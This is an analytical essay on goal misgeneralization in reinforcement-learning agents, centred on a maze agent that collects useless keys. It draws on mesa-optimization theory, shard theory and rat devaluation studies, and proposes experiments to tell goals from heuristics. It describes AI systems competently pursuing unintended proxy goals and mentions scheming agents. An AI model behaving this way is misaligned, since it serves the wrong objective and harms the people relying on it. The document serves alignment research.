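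Langosco and colleagues give two reasons for an agent to learn a proxy, and one of them, the proxy's simplicity, seems to apply to all three games. An agent can head for a key, a shield or a tree as soon as it recognises one. To act well once items become useless or harmful, it has to compare keys with chests or shields with monsters, or respond to the number of trees. Nobody has measured how much harder this is for these networks to learn, so simplicity is a plausible but unproven explanation.

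They suggest their other reason, more frequent progress, specifically for the key collector. Keys give no reward themselves, but frequent progress can still matter because each useful key raises the critic's prediction. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010) compare such predictions to secondary rewards in animals, things that become rewarding because they predict food or another primary reward.

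Frequency explains less in the other games. The shield game starts with as many apples as shields, and apples give reward directly. Shields probably attracted the agent because they prevented so many losses. In Tree Gridworld, felling trees is both the proxy and the source of reward, so the agent doesn't encounter one more often than the other. The difference is in timing, since the reward for felling a tree comes at once and the lost growth is spread over many later steps.

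### When a proxy reward helps

Langosco and colleagues also cite Singh and colleagues' finding that agents with limited experience or computing power can earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy. In one supporting experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. There is one worm at a time, at the end of a corridor, and the bird can see it only from the same square. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other corridors. Singh and colleagues define the bird's fitness as the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

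| Reward the agent trained on | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the agent moved at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, plus a larger weight on actions it had not tried recently | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded only for eating did worst because its planner treated the current observation as complete information, so it could not keep track of which corridors it had just searched. It predicted food where it had found food before and got stuck. Adding a reward for actions it had taken less recently kept the agent searching, even though its model of the world was just as poor.

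Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested how this benefit depends on the agent's limitations. They let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. At intermediate planning depths, adding the reward for less recent actions helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. The added reward made no difference to an agent that couldn't plan at all, or to one that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was enough to reach the worm from anywhere.

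A proxy reward can also be too strong. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent had to open a box and eat the food on the next step, before it escaped. They tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best one gave some reward for opening boxes as well as for eating. Some other reward functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents did not stop to eat. These agents overvalued an instrumental step, much as the key collector did.

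The difference is where the overvaluation came from. Singh and colleagues searched for useful rewards and gave them to their agents, whereas Langosco and colleagues never rewarded keys. The worm experiment shows that valuing something other than the final goal can help a limited agent, but not that an agent rewarded only for the final goal will come to value something else on its own. The key collector was limited, with no memory and no built-in planning, but no experiment has tested whether a stronger preference for keys helped it open more chests in training.

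### The comparison with human appetite

The same idea is behind the comparison with evolution. Natural selection favours genetic fitness, but as Langosco and colleagues point out, people tend to care more about food or love than about having as many descendants as possible. To explain this, Singh and colleagues quote Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that a person who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming directly at that goal, but that for anyone who knows less, it helps to value intermediate steps such as eating.

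Barnett's comparison with calories fits the key game in one respect, because both calories and keys went from scarce to plentiful. A reader of his proposal added the opposite case of sunlight and companionship, which used to be easy to get. Many people now miss them but make little effort to seek them out. The tree agent resembles these people, since it had plenty of standing trees early on and did nothing to preserve them.

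The comparison fails on how the proxy arises. Evolution shaped the human reward system over many generations, so people are born finding food rewarding. The key collector started with no tendency to collect keys and learned one within a single training run, from a reward for chests. In Singh and colleagues' terms, food is a primary reward and a key is a secondary one.

Singh and colleagues note that a secondary reward loses its power in animals unless it is often paired with the primary reward it predicts, while a built-in reward doesn't need such pairing. People can crave sugar all their lives because eating it remains rewarding. A key that opens nothing brings no reward, so an agent that kept learning among useless keys should gradually value them less. The corrected key agents of 2025 and the shield agents trained on longer episodes are consistent with this. The 2022 key collector could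 not adjust in this way because the researchers tested it after its learning had stopped.

People can't learn from their lifetime number of descendants in time to act on it, so evolution had to work through rewards that arrive sooner. The designers of the key game didn't have this problem, because opening a chest gives the agent a reward within the same episode, often a few dozen steps after it picks up the key. The human case is therefore good evidence that proxies can persist after they stop being useful, but weak evidence about how often training on a correct and prompt reward will produce them.

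### Predicting which proxy an agent will learn

The marginal value shows where training does not determine an agent's behaviour, but not what the agent will do there. Shah and colleagues similarly note that their account establishes that both the intended and the unintended goal are possible, but does not predict which one training will produce.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* shows how difficult such a prediction can be. The study trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. When they then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, apparently because of its colour. Several had no preference, although they found their way through the maze just as well.

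When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose it over the yellow gem, more likely because they detected yellow as a mixture of red and green than because they preferred the line's shape. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the image's green channel would go for a green line, while one that relied on the red channel would go for the yellow gem. On a plain black background, agents choosing between a red and a green line split roughly evenly.

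The researchers also found a weakness in Langosco and colleagues' original result. Shrinking the image before passing it to the agent erased the line in about half of the sampled mazes, but erased the gem in only about a fifth. Some of the original agent's apparent preference for yellow may therefore have been a failure to see the line.

Colour channels don't fully explain the agents' choices. An agent's preference between the two lines accounted for only about half of the variation in how often it chose the gem. The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line that was visible in only one channel against a black background, and expected no goal misgeneralization. But when these agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, they again split roughly evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

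The key collector's proxy is probably less arbitrary, but these results are still evidence against confident claims that agents will learn whichever proxy looks simplest to a person. Someone who tested only with the red line would have concluded that agents prefer colour to shape, but many of the same agents would have seemed to prefer shape when tested with the green line.

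## Do the agents treat the items as ends, or follow rules that suited training?

Suppose a key collector walks past a chest it could open and fetches a key it will never use. It may want keys for their own sake, want them only in situations that resemble its training, or want nothing and simply respond to the sight of a key. Any of these would explain the detour, but they imply different behavior elsewhere.

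### Three readings of one detour

If keys have become an end, the agent chooses its moves because they lead to keys. It should keep collecting them when no chests are left, and give up chests for keys when it can't have both. It should also use a way of getting keys that training never rewarded, as soon as it can foresee that it will get keys that way.

An agent might instead have a preference that is active only in certain contexts. Many people care intensely about winning a card game while they are playing and hardly at all an hour later. Similarly, an agent that collects keys might value them only in the presence of something all its training mazes had in common, such as a locked chest on the screen. It would then go a long way for a useless key while a locked chest remained, but lose interest in keys after opening the last one.

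An agent with only a heuristic, such as "when a key is in view, move towards it", would keep collecting keys after opening the last chest, as would an agent that treats keys as ends. The heuristic agent would fail where its usual response to a key no longer gets it the key.

The rule can't be very crude, because the agent found its way through mazes it had never seen. But an agent can be good at finding routes without treating its destination as an end. A car's navigation system, for example, searches for the best route but has no desire to arrive. The key collector's network may likewise compute good routes and still choose keys as destinations by reflex.

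| Situation | Keys are an end | Preference active in some contexts | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys remain but no chests | Goes on collecting | Stops, if a visible chest was the cue | Goes on collecting |
| The agent can reach a key or a chest, but not both | Takes the key, if keys matter more to it than chests | Takes the key, if the context is right | Follows whichever sight triggers the stronger response |
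| There is a new way to get keys | Uses it once it can foresee the result | Uses it, if the context is right | Ignores it |
| Something looks like a key but is not one | Leaves it alone, if it can tell the difference | Leaves it alone, if it can tell the difference | Moves towards it |

The difference affects what happens when an agent's predictions improve. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will do and one that scores the results. Better predictions would normally make such an agent fail less often in new situations, but they make it more effective at pursuing the wrong thing if the scores are wrong. An agent that has only a heuristic makes no plans that better predictions could improve.

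*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines a case where an AI assistant certainly confuses means with ends. The assistant learns what a person wants by watching their choices, and common methods for doing this fail to separate what the person wants for itself from what they want as a means. The paper gives a simple example in which the outcome is very bad, even though the assistant is rewarded for the steps a person takes on the way to their goal. This assistant acts to maximize a learned reward function that treats means as ends, but it is disputed whether anything inside the key collector plays that role.

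### What the two definitions measure

Neither of the formal definitions of goal misgeneralization was designed to separate these readings. Written out, the test of goal-directedness that Langosco and colleagues devised compares two probabilities for a path τ (tau):

p_agent(τ) = Σ w(R) p(τ | R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ w(d) p(τ | d), summed over possible fixed rules d

The weights w express how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. A "device" is a system that maps observations to actions by a fixed rule. By this definition, an agent's goal has misgeneralized if the agent earns little reward in the new setting and p_agent is larger than p_device, on average, for the paths it takes there.

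For the scripted paths on the 20-by-20 grid, each possible goal was to reach one particular square. Each device detected only whether the cell ahead was empty, a wall, the start or the goal, and responded with one of four moves. Apart from occasional random moves, this allows only 256 different rules.

| Scripted path | −log p_agent | −log p_device | Probability that the path is goal-directed |
|---|---|---|---|
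| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| To the old position, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wandering from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number in the middle columns means a more probable path. For the path to the old position, the difference of 15.9 makes the goal explanation about 8 million times as probable as the rule explanation. The wandering path consisted largely of 50 random moves, and guessing one of four moves 50 times gives 50 × log 4, or about 69. The rules thus explain that path about as well as chance does, and the test attributes it to a device only because goals explain it slightly worse.

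No trained agent produced any of these paths, so the figure of 0.9999 is not a measurement of the key collector. Applying the same calculation to the key collector would not settle whether it treats keys as ends or follows a rule. The 256 rules look only one cell ahead, so they do not include "take the shortest route to the nearest visible key". An agent that followed that rule exactly would walk straight to one key after another, and the test would very probably count each walk as goal-directed.

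Letting the devices see the whole maze would add this rule to the comparison, along with a huge number of others. The result would then depend heavily on the starting weights. If every possible table of responses started with the same weight, the one sensible rule for reaching keys would have almost no weight, and the comparison would strongly favor the goal explanation. If simple rules started with more weight, the rule might do as well as the goal. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that useful weights are hard to choose even for goals.

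Shah and colleagues use a definition that doesn't need these calculations. An agent's behaviour is consistent with a goal if one can view it as performing some task well. They took this idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means predicting what a system will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. An agent is capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with little further tuning compared with learning it from scratch. Its goal has misgeneralized if, in the new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

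This definition deliberately covers systems that few people would say want anything. In one example, Shah and colleagues gave a large language model ten sample dialogues in which it asked for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it asked what 6 was. They describe its misgeneralized goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. In another example, taken from earlier research, an image classifier was more likely to judge a skin lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. They describe its goal as detecting rulers.

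A model that outputs the question "What is 6?" has very likely learned a pattern from its examples, and nothing suggests that it values questions. Yet it meets the definition of goal misgeneralization, as does an agent that schemes to get what it wants. So calling the key collector a case of goal misgeneralization is compatible with all three readings.

Shah and colleagues also accept that an agent's behaviour in a given setting can fit more than one goal, and their definition requires only one unintended goal that fits. For example, an agent that gathers every key and then opens every chest performs well at both "collect keys" and "collect all the keys, then open the chests". If speed doesn't matter, it also performs the intended task well, in which case its goal has not misgeneralized.

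There are good reasons to define the failure by behaviour: an AI system's behaviour affects the people who use it, and someone can establish that an agent competently does the wrong thing without first understanding its network. But a behavioural definition doesn't explain the failure, and the explanation affects what to expect from the agent in the next unfamiliar setting.

### How far the behaviour supports an end

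The best evidence that the agent came to treat keys as ends is how far it went to collect them. But a long detour is weaker evidence of a strong desire in this agent than it would be in a person. The agent very probably saw the whole maze at once, so a rule that responds to any visible key would send it across the maze as readily as across a corridor. Training also did little to discourage long trips, and the actor does not weigh the time they take when it chooses a move.

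The agent tried to reach the keys in the inventory display, even though doing so reduced its reward. This is weaker evidence that it treated keys as ends than it seems, because the display showed keys it already had. An agent that valued having keys would have no reason to go there. At most, this agent valued picking keys up and mistook the pictures for keys it had not collected.

Going to the display of key pictures fits the other readings equally well. An agent that values keys as an end would go there if it mistook the pictures for real keys. An agent that follows the rule "move towards anything that looks like a key" would also go there, but it would not be making a mistake, because its rule only requires that something look like a key.

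The length of the chase is not strong evidence either. A person who spent an hour trying to pick up a painted coin would have ignored much evidence that it was not real, but the key collector had no memory and could not learn from a failed attempt. Whenever it saw the same picture, it had the same chance of making each move, so it kept repeating the same faulty response.

If keys are an end for the key-collecting agent, the end must be picking them up rather than holding them. Opening a chest uses up a key, so an agent that wanted to hold as many keys as possible would avoid chests. It would have earned almost nothing in training, whereas the key collector scored well. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a proxy goal of this form, but the paper assumes that goal and does not find it inside an agent.

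The key collector also opened chests at least some of the time. This suggests that it didn't care only about keys, though it may have valued both keys and opening chests as ends. The behavior also fits an agent that values keys only as a means but misjudges how many it needs. Such an agent would gather all the keys in case they proved useful, then open all the chests.

The evidence from shields is just as ambiguous. Agents trained on 25-step episodes kept collecting shields on a grid with no monsters, but they also collected apples. They may have valued both items as ends, one more than the other, or followed two competing rules. Their preference for shields may also have weakened, without disappearing, when the monsters were gone.

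Correct behaviour doesn't prove that an agent treats an item as a means, so the same problem arises with the agents trained on 100-step episodes. They collected shields while monsters were around and almost stopped afterwards, as we would expect if they understood what shields are for. But an agent would also behave this way if seeing a monster switched on a preference for shields, or if it followed the rule "if there are monsters, go to shields; otherwise go to apples".

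The tree agent is little help with this question because felling a tree earned reward directly and was never merely a means to it. The dispute about that agent is over what it had been able to learn about regrowth.

### Whether the agent searches for ways to get keys

Some researchers think that whether an agent has a goal depends on how its network works, not on what it does. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents internally. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the search for a design that works was done by the person who designed it and the cap itself does no searching.

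"Risks from Learned Optimization" distinguishes two kinds of objective. A system's behavioural objective is the one it appears to pursue, and even a bottle cap has one in a trivial sense. A mesa-objective is the one that a trained optimizer, or mesa-optimizer, actually uses in its search. Langosco and colleagues inferred the behavioural objective "collect as many keys as possible" from watching the agent. For keys to be an end in the strict sense, the network must also contain a mesa-objective that concerns keys, which video of the agent's behaviour could not establish.

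If the key collector were a mesa-optimizer, it would be an example of what Hubinger and colleagues call side-effect alignment, in which pursuing the proxy also produces the intended result as long as conditions resemble training. Their example is a robot that wants to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. It keeps a house clean until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. Similarly, an agent that gathers keys in a maze full of chests will keep running into chests and opening them.

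Their term "instrumental alignment" describes an agent that pursues the intended result as a means to the proxy. A robot whose goal is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner will clean the floor, but it will empty a plant pot if that is easier. Keys have the reverse relationship, since they are a means to opening chests. The key collector would fit the term only if opening chests got it more keys, but opening a chest uses one up.

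Hubinger and colleagues also suggest why a mesa-optimizer might pursue a proxy before the intended goal. An agent pursuing keys needs to predict only which moves lead to keys, while one that pursues keys to open chests must also represent how keys lead to chests, which doesn't help until it has learned the rest of the task. Gradual training may therefore produce the simpler agent first. The argument applies to the key game to some extent, but the agent received no reward until it opened chests, so it had to learn some response to them early on.

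The same researchers did not expect systems like the key collector to be optimizers. They thought that for many of the models of the time, training would do most of the optimizing and leave a network of "highly-tuned heuristics". They illustrate the trade-off with a simple model. Let P be the amount of optimization that training can do, and N the number of situations that each need a completely different policy. Let x be the amount of search the trained network does for itself, and f(x) the amount of optimization that training must use to produce a network capable of it. The total optimization available for each situation is then

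(P − f(x)) / N + x

Optimization during training has to cover all N situations, but the network's own search can focus entirely on the current one. A little more internal search is therefore worthwhile as long as training needs less than N times that amount of optimization to produce it.

N is hard to count in the key game. The researchers trained the agent on 100,000 mazes, but one rule for choosing the next destination works in nearly all of them, so N is close to 1 for that part of the task. For route-finding, N is large because the route is different in every maze. The model thus gives some reason to expect a network that searches for routes but chooses destinations by rule, which would satisfy part of the definition of an optimizer without treating keys as an end. Even the search for routes is less likely because the key collector has no memory, and Hubinger and colleagues expect search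 to be easier for networks that can store intermediate results.

A common objection is that this question matters less than it seems to, because an agent that competently pursues the wrong thing can do damage whether or not it conducts a search. Langosco and colleagues do not claim to have demonstrated mesa-optimization, and they state that goal misgeneralization can occur without it. Shah and colleagues do not require it either. Hubinger and colleagues weaken their case by conceding that nobody has a general and precise definition of an optimizer. They are also unsure whether search is necessary or sufficient for an agent to have a coherent objective.

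Their best reply is that the two accounts predict different behavior in unfamiliar situations. A mesa-optimizer works out its actions from its objective, so it can still pursue that objective effectively there, whereas a set of heuristics has no objective to work from. If someone added a lever that released keys from the ceiling, an agent that valued keys as an end and could foresee what the lever did would pull it. A heuristic for approaching visible keys would have no effect until the keys had fallen.

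Ngo and colleagues use a looser definition. A policy plans towards internally represented goals if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to outcomes the policy favours. The predictions and goals can be implicit in the connections of a single network, as they would have to be in the key collector, rather than separate components.

They use the key experiment to introduce misgeneralized goals and call collecting keys "goal-directed behavior", but this does not commit them to saying that the agent had an internal goal. They regard it as an open question how far networks without a built-in planner have such goals, though they cite signs that the ingredients can appear. In a simple car-racing game, for example, agents trained only on reward also learned to predict the results of their actions.

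A critic could object that this makes the key collector a poor illustration. Ngo and colleagues' main argument is about AI systems that plan towards goals, and an agent that approaches keys by reflex would not be an early version of such a system. They partly anticipate this objection, arguing that their case does not depend on what existing networks do, because planning is often an efficient way to use limited data and developers will build systems that do more of it. That defence of their forecast is reasonable, but the key collector is then an example of how correct rewards can produce the wrong behaviour, not evidence that small networks form goals.

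"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" attributes such failures to spurious correlations between reward and features of the environment, which is also slightly off for this case. The term suits the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level although reaching the end had never itself been rewarded. But keys really did cause chests to open, and nearly every key was useful in training. The agent's experience contained a true causal connection but no sign of where that connection stops.

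### Preferences that depend on context

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope have defended a general version of the context-bound reading, which they call shard theory. On this view, an agent's values consist of many separate influences on its decisions, each strengthened by past reward and active in certain contexts. This fits Turner's argument that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Those computations took place in particular situations, so one would expect similar situations to trigger them again.

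On this account, reward strengthened two attractions in the key collector, one to keys and one to chests, each with its own triggers. In training, the two alternated in a way that worked well. When many keys were in view, the attraction to keys was active nearly all the time and usually overrode the attraction to chests. This explains why the agent opened some chests but left the last one until it had gathered the keys. The explanation doesn't depend on the agent having a single overriding goal or having no goals at all.

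The scores that Brown and Young fitted to their agents' choices are some of the most direct evidence on whether small maze agents have anything like preferences, because random or confused behaviour would not be so orderly. The scores also reflected the objects' appearance. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and cross-shaped objects most strongly influenced what agents learned to pursue.

An agent can rank objects consistently without having a preference in any rich sense. A network might only measure how closely each object resembles the red cross it was trained to reach, with a response of 3 for a red cross, 2 for a blue cross and 1 for a red ring. With Brown and Young's formula, it would choose the red cross over the blue cross 73% of the time, the blue cross over the red ring 73% of the time, and the red cross over the red ring 88% of the time. These choices are consistent even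 though the agent is only matching pictures, so consistency rules out erratic behaviour but not a heuristic.

The experiment also could not detect whether an object's attraction depends on context. Shard theory would predict that the attraction of a key depends on what else is in the scene, such as the number of chests in view. But each test maze contained two objects, neither of which was a means to the other, and nothing else in the maze changed what they were worth.

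The main weakness of the context-bound reading is that it fits almost any behaviour. If an agent stops collecting shields when the monsters are gone, defenders of the reading can say that the presence of monsters was the relevant context. If it continues, they can say that the context was broader, such as being in the game. But a preference that is active everywhere in the game is hard to tell apart from an end. The reading is informative only when someone specifies the context before looking at the behaviour. Its defenders can fairly reply that the other readings have the same problem, since one can also adjust a proposed goal or rule after the fact.

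### How much a heuristic can explain

Sceptics can say that the agent's behaviour can be explained without supposing that it treats keys as ends, as one reader of Barnett's proposal suspected. The network had no memory or built-in planning, and nothing it was rewarded for in training required it to represent keys as a goal. A response to key-shaped patterns would explain both the detours and the trips to the inventory display, the latter without any extra assumptions.

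*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar attraction in a much larger and very different system, a language-model agent tested in simulated worlds. When a locked door blocked the way to its goal, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal every time. But objects that looked like goals and had no use in the task also systematically influenced its behaviour. The researchers conjecture that the agent had learned associations, such as between keys and progress in games, and did not always suppress them in favour of its instructed task.

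If this explanation is right, an agent can use a key correctly as a means and still be drawn to a useless object by habit, so it would be risky to infer from attraction alone that the agent treats the object as an end. But the explanation is a conjecture, and a language model could have learned the association from many descriptions of games, whereas the key collector could learn only from its mazes.

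The heuristic reading needs more than a single rule for approaching visible keys, because the agent apparently opened at least one chest while a key was still in view. It also needs a rule for chests and a way of deciding which rule applies. If that decision depends on how near each object is and how many keys the agent holds, the heuristic starts to resemble a set of weighted preferences. As a collection of rules handles more situations correctly, there is less to gain by insisting that the agent has no preferences.

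Hubinger and colleagues bring the two views closer by suggesting that a proxy goal can be a form of advance computation, in which training finds what tends to be useful so that the agent need not work it out each time. Without such shortcuts, they point out, a child would avoid stubbing its toe only after working out that the injury might slightly reduce its chances of having children 20 years later. Because people avoid pain for its own sake, they don't need to do this calculation.

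A desire for keys and a rule for approaching them would both be shortcuts, because either would let the network skip checking, at every step, whether a key still has a chest to open. Training could put the shortcut in the agent's goals or in its responses to the picture it sees. An agent that has keys as a goal can still use everything it knows to find a new way to one, while a small change to the picture may be enough to stop an agent that follows the rule.

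## Tests that could tell an end from a rule

Psychologists face a similar question about rats. A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it expects the food and wants it, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. In both cases, the rat keeps pressing as long as the food is good. To tell the two apart, experimenters make the food worthless to the rat and see whether it still presses, a procedure called outcome devaluation.

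### Spoiling the reward

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. According to Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, the rats earned 50 rewards at one per press and another 50 at an average of one per nine presses, or about 500 presses in all. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the food it had worked for by making the rats ill after they ate it. They gave the control group an aversion to the free food instead.

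In the test, pressing the lever produced no food. If it had produced the spoiled food, even a rat that pressed by reflex could have learned to stop. Rats with an aversion to the food they had worked for pressed less than the controls. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill, and a later test showed that their aversions were about equally strong. The rats must have learned which food the lever produced.

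Longer training can change the result. Nelson describes a 1982 experiment in which Adams let rats earn either 100 or 500 food rewards, then gave some of them an aversion to the food. Rats with the aversion pressed less than their controls if they had earned 100 rewards, but about as much as their controls if they had earned 500. When pressing produced food again, all the rats with the aversion cut back, so the heavily trained rats had acquired it even though it hadn't affected their pressing until they got the food. Psychologists call such behaviour a habit. Long training does not always produce one, and in some experiments with several actions and rewards, rats stayed sensitive to the loss of value.

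Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explain these results with two ways of choosing an action. In tree search, an animal works out the likely consequences of each action and what they are worth now. In caching, it relies on a stored value for each action, with no record of which reward the value came from. Spoiling the food changes the result of tree search immediately, but a stored value stays the same until the animal has new experience of the action.

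Daw and colleagues propose that the brain uses whichever estimate is more certain. Tree search makes better use of limited experience, so its estimate tends to be more certain early in training. But every extra step of search adds error, which favours caching for well-practised actions several steps from the reward. If the key collector were like a rat, fetching a key would therefore be more likely to become a habit than opening a chest.

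Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, tested a similar sequence. Sixteen thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sugar water. Immediately afterwards, eight of them received an injection that made them ill. The other eight received it six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar water. In a test without sugar water the next day, the rats that had been injected immediately performed the second action less often than the others, but the first action just as often.

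The earlier action still seemed to depend on the reward. In a second experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar water again after their illness also performed the earlier action less. They apparently had to taste it to discover that they no longer liked it. An agent may thus persist with a means because it has not yet learned that the outcome is worthless.

If an animal stops working for an outcome after it is devalued, the work was probably a means to that outcome. If it continues, psychologists usually infer a habit, since few would suppose that rats value pressing levers for its own sake. But if the key-collecting agent kept collecting keys after chests lost their value, keys might be an end for it, or it might be following a heuristic. A further test could devalue the keys themselves. An agent that wanted keys should then stop collecting them, while one following a heuristic should continue.

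### Devaluing chests and keys for a network

The rat experiment relies on the rat remembering its new aversion during the test. It would not work on the 2022 key collector as it stands, because that agent can't detect a change in reward. If researchers set the reward for chests to zero, the agent would receive the same images and make the same moves, whatever its goal.

Researchers could instead train a new agent with a coloured marker on the screen. Opening a chest gives a reward of 1 when the marker is green and -1 when it is red. During training, the marker is green in every maze with keys on the floor. The agent learns about the red marker only in mazes where it starts with keys in its inventory and there are none on the floor. The test maze has both keys on the floor and a red marker. An agent that collects keys in order to open chests should leave those keys on the floor. For a control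 group like the one in the rat experiment, the marker could show the value of an unrelated object.

Devaluing keys would require another way of getting them, such as a pad that adds a key to the inventory when the agent steps on it. The agent could learn from the pad that each key reduces its reward by 2, more than a chest is worth, when a second marker appears. If keys were an end, the agent should then also stop walking to keys on the floor when that marker is present. If it were following a rule to approach visible keys, it would keep walking to them.

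If the agent kept collecting, neither test would be conclusive. The network might have learned about the marker and about floor keys separately and never combined the two, much as the rats had to taste the sugar water before they changed their behaviour.

### A protocol for the key game

Other tests need only different levels or rewards. The 2025 version of the game suits these tests because it displays carried keys separately. Before training, though, researchers would have to remove the rule that ends an episode once the agent has opened every chest it can. With that rule, a level without chests would end immediately, and an agent that values keys would have good reason to collect them all before opening the last chest.

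Once the rule is gone, a simple test is to place ten keys and no chests in a level and count the keys the agent collects in 128 steps. An agent that seeks keys only when it sees a chest should ignore them. But an agent that treats keys as a means might still collect them, because the level offers nothing more useful to do. The shield game avoids this problem because the agent can always collect apples instead.

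A choice between a key and a chest is more informative. Suppose the agent already holds a key, the only chest is 10 steps away in one direction, and a useless key is d steps away in the other. An agent that treats keys only as a means should go to the chest first at every distance. For an agent that values both as ends, let a chest be worth 1 and a key k. The two orders are then worth

kγᵈ + γ²ᵈ⁺¹⁰ if it fetches the key first, and

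γ¹⁰ + kγᵈ⁺²⁰ if it opens the chest first.

With a discount factor of 0.999, these are equal when d is almost 10k. An agent that values a key as much as a chest should therefore go to whichever is nearer, and one that values a key twice as much as a chest should fetch the key first if it is less than 20 steps away. Researchers could estimate k from the distance at which the agent switches, then move the chest to 20 steps and check that the switching distance doubles.

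Adding walls can test whether the agent considers walking distance. A key might be three cells away in the picture but 30 steps away on foot. An agent that considers walking distance should treat this key as distant, while a heuristic based on nearness in the picture would send the agent after it. A more elaborate heuristic could respond to walking distance, so passing this test would rule out only the simpler kind. Even if keys are an end, the switch may not be sharp, because a 20-step delay reduces the value of a chest by only 2%.

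In the last test, the agent resumes learning, but only in levels that contain chests, and each key it collects reduces its reward by 2. Once it stops collecting keys there, researchers turn learning off and return the agent to levels with ten keys and no chests. If keys were an end for the agent and retraining removed that end, it should ignore keys in these levels too. If retraining changed only how it responds to the levels it was retrained on, it may start collecting keys again.

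| Test | Keys are an end | Preference tied to visible chests | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten keys, no chests | Collects the keys | Ignores the keys | Collects the keys |
| A chest 10 steps away, a useless key at increasing distances | Switches to the chest at about 10k steps | Same, since a chest is in view | Switches according to how near the key looks |
| Ten keys, no chests, after keys cost 2 in levels with chests | Ignores the keys | Ignores them, as before | May collect them again |
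| Floor keys, after the agent learned from the pad that keys are costly | Ignores the keys | Ignores the keys | Collects the keys |

The predictions for the retraining test are the least certain. A single general rule for approaching keys might weaken everywhere, just as an end would, and an agent that values keys as an end might learn to suppress its pursuit of them only where there are chests.

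The speed of retraining is also hard to interpret. The best measure is the number of keys that the agent picks up after they start to lower its reward and before it stops, since an agent that rarely meets keys has little chance to learn. But fast learning would not prove that the agent had treated keys as a means. In *Stimulus control of habits*, making rats averse to their sugar pellets did not reduce their lever pressing while pressing delivered no pellets. Once it delivered them again, those rats pressed less than rats without the aversion. A habit can therefore weaken quickly when its consequences are bad. Retraining speed is better evidence of how firmly the agent has learned a behaviour than of what drives it.

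### Comparing the agent with written programs

One way to make Barnett's comparison with a key-collecting program and a chest-opening program is to run all three in the same mazes and calculate

(K_agent − K_chest) / (K_key − K_chest)

where K is the number of keys each picks up. If the chest program picks up four keys, the key program ten and the agent eight, the agent scores 4/6, or 0.67. The count for the chest program includes any useless keys that lie in its way, so they don't make the agent look greedier than it is.

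A score near 1 would still not show that the agent treated keys as an end, because the key program itself may only follow a rule. The agent could be compared with two versions of the key program, one that always walks to the nearest key and one that plans the shortest route past all the keys. In a corridor with one key three cells to the left, one two cells to the right and one eight cells to the right, the nearest-key program goes right, then left, then right again, taking 18 steps. The planner goes left first and takes 14. If a trained agent often went left first in such corridors, a rule of approaching the nearest key could not explain its behavior.

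### Reading the critic

The critic's value estimates can be measured without changing the game. Langosco and colleagues showed the CoinRun critic 950 pictures from different stages of the levels, some with a coin visible and some without. The coin made no significant difference to the critic's estimates at any stage. Because these estimates did not match the behavior of the actor, which ran on past the end wall, they conclude that the two have different inductive biases. They also point out that the actor could pursue the wrong goal even if the critic had learned the correct values.

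The same measurement for keys would involve adding a key to a picture and recording how much the predicted return rises:

| Picture before the key appears | Correct rise in value |
|---|---|
| No key in hand, one chest | Almost 1 if both are nearby |
| One key in hand, one chest | 0 |
| No key in hand, no chests | 0 |

If the estimate rose by about the same amount in all three cases, the critic would have learned that keys are valuable regardless of chests. If it rose only in the first case and the actor still went for useless keys, the critic's predictions could not explain the mistake. The network would then contain enough information to tell useful keys from useless ones, but the actor might not be using it. Neither result would show that the agent valued keys as an end.

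Researchers also use saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), changing the score displayed on a game screen reduced agents' performance by different amounts but produced similar maps. A map that highlighted keys would therefore not establish how the agent used them. A better test would be to erase the key icons from the 2022 agent's inventory display and see whether it still heads for the corner.

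### Looking for plans inside the network

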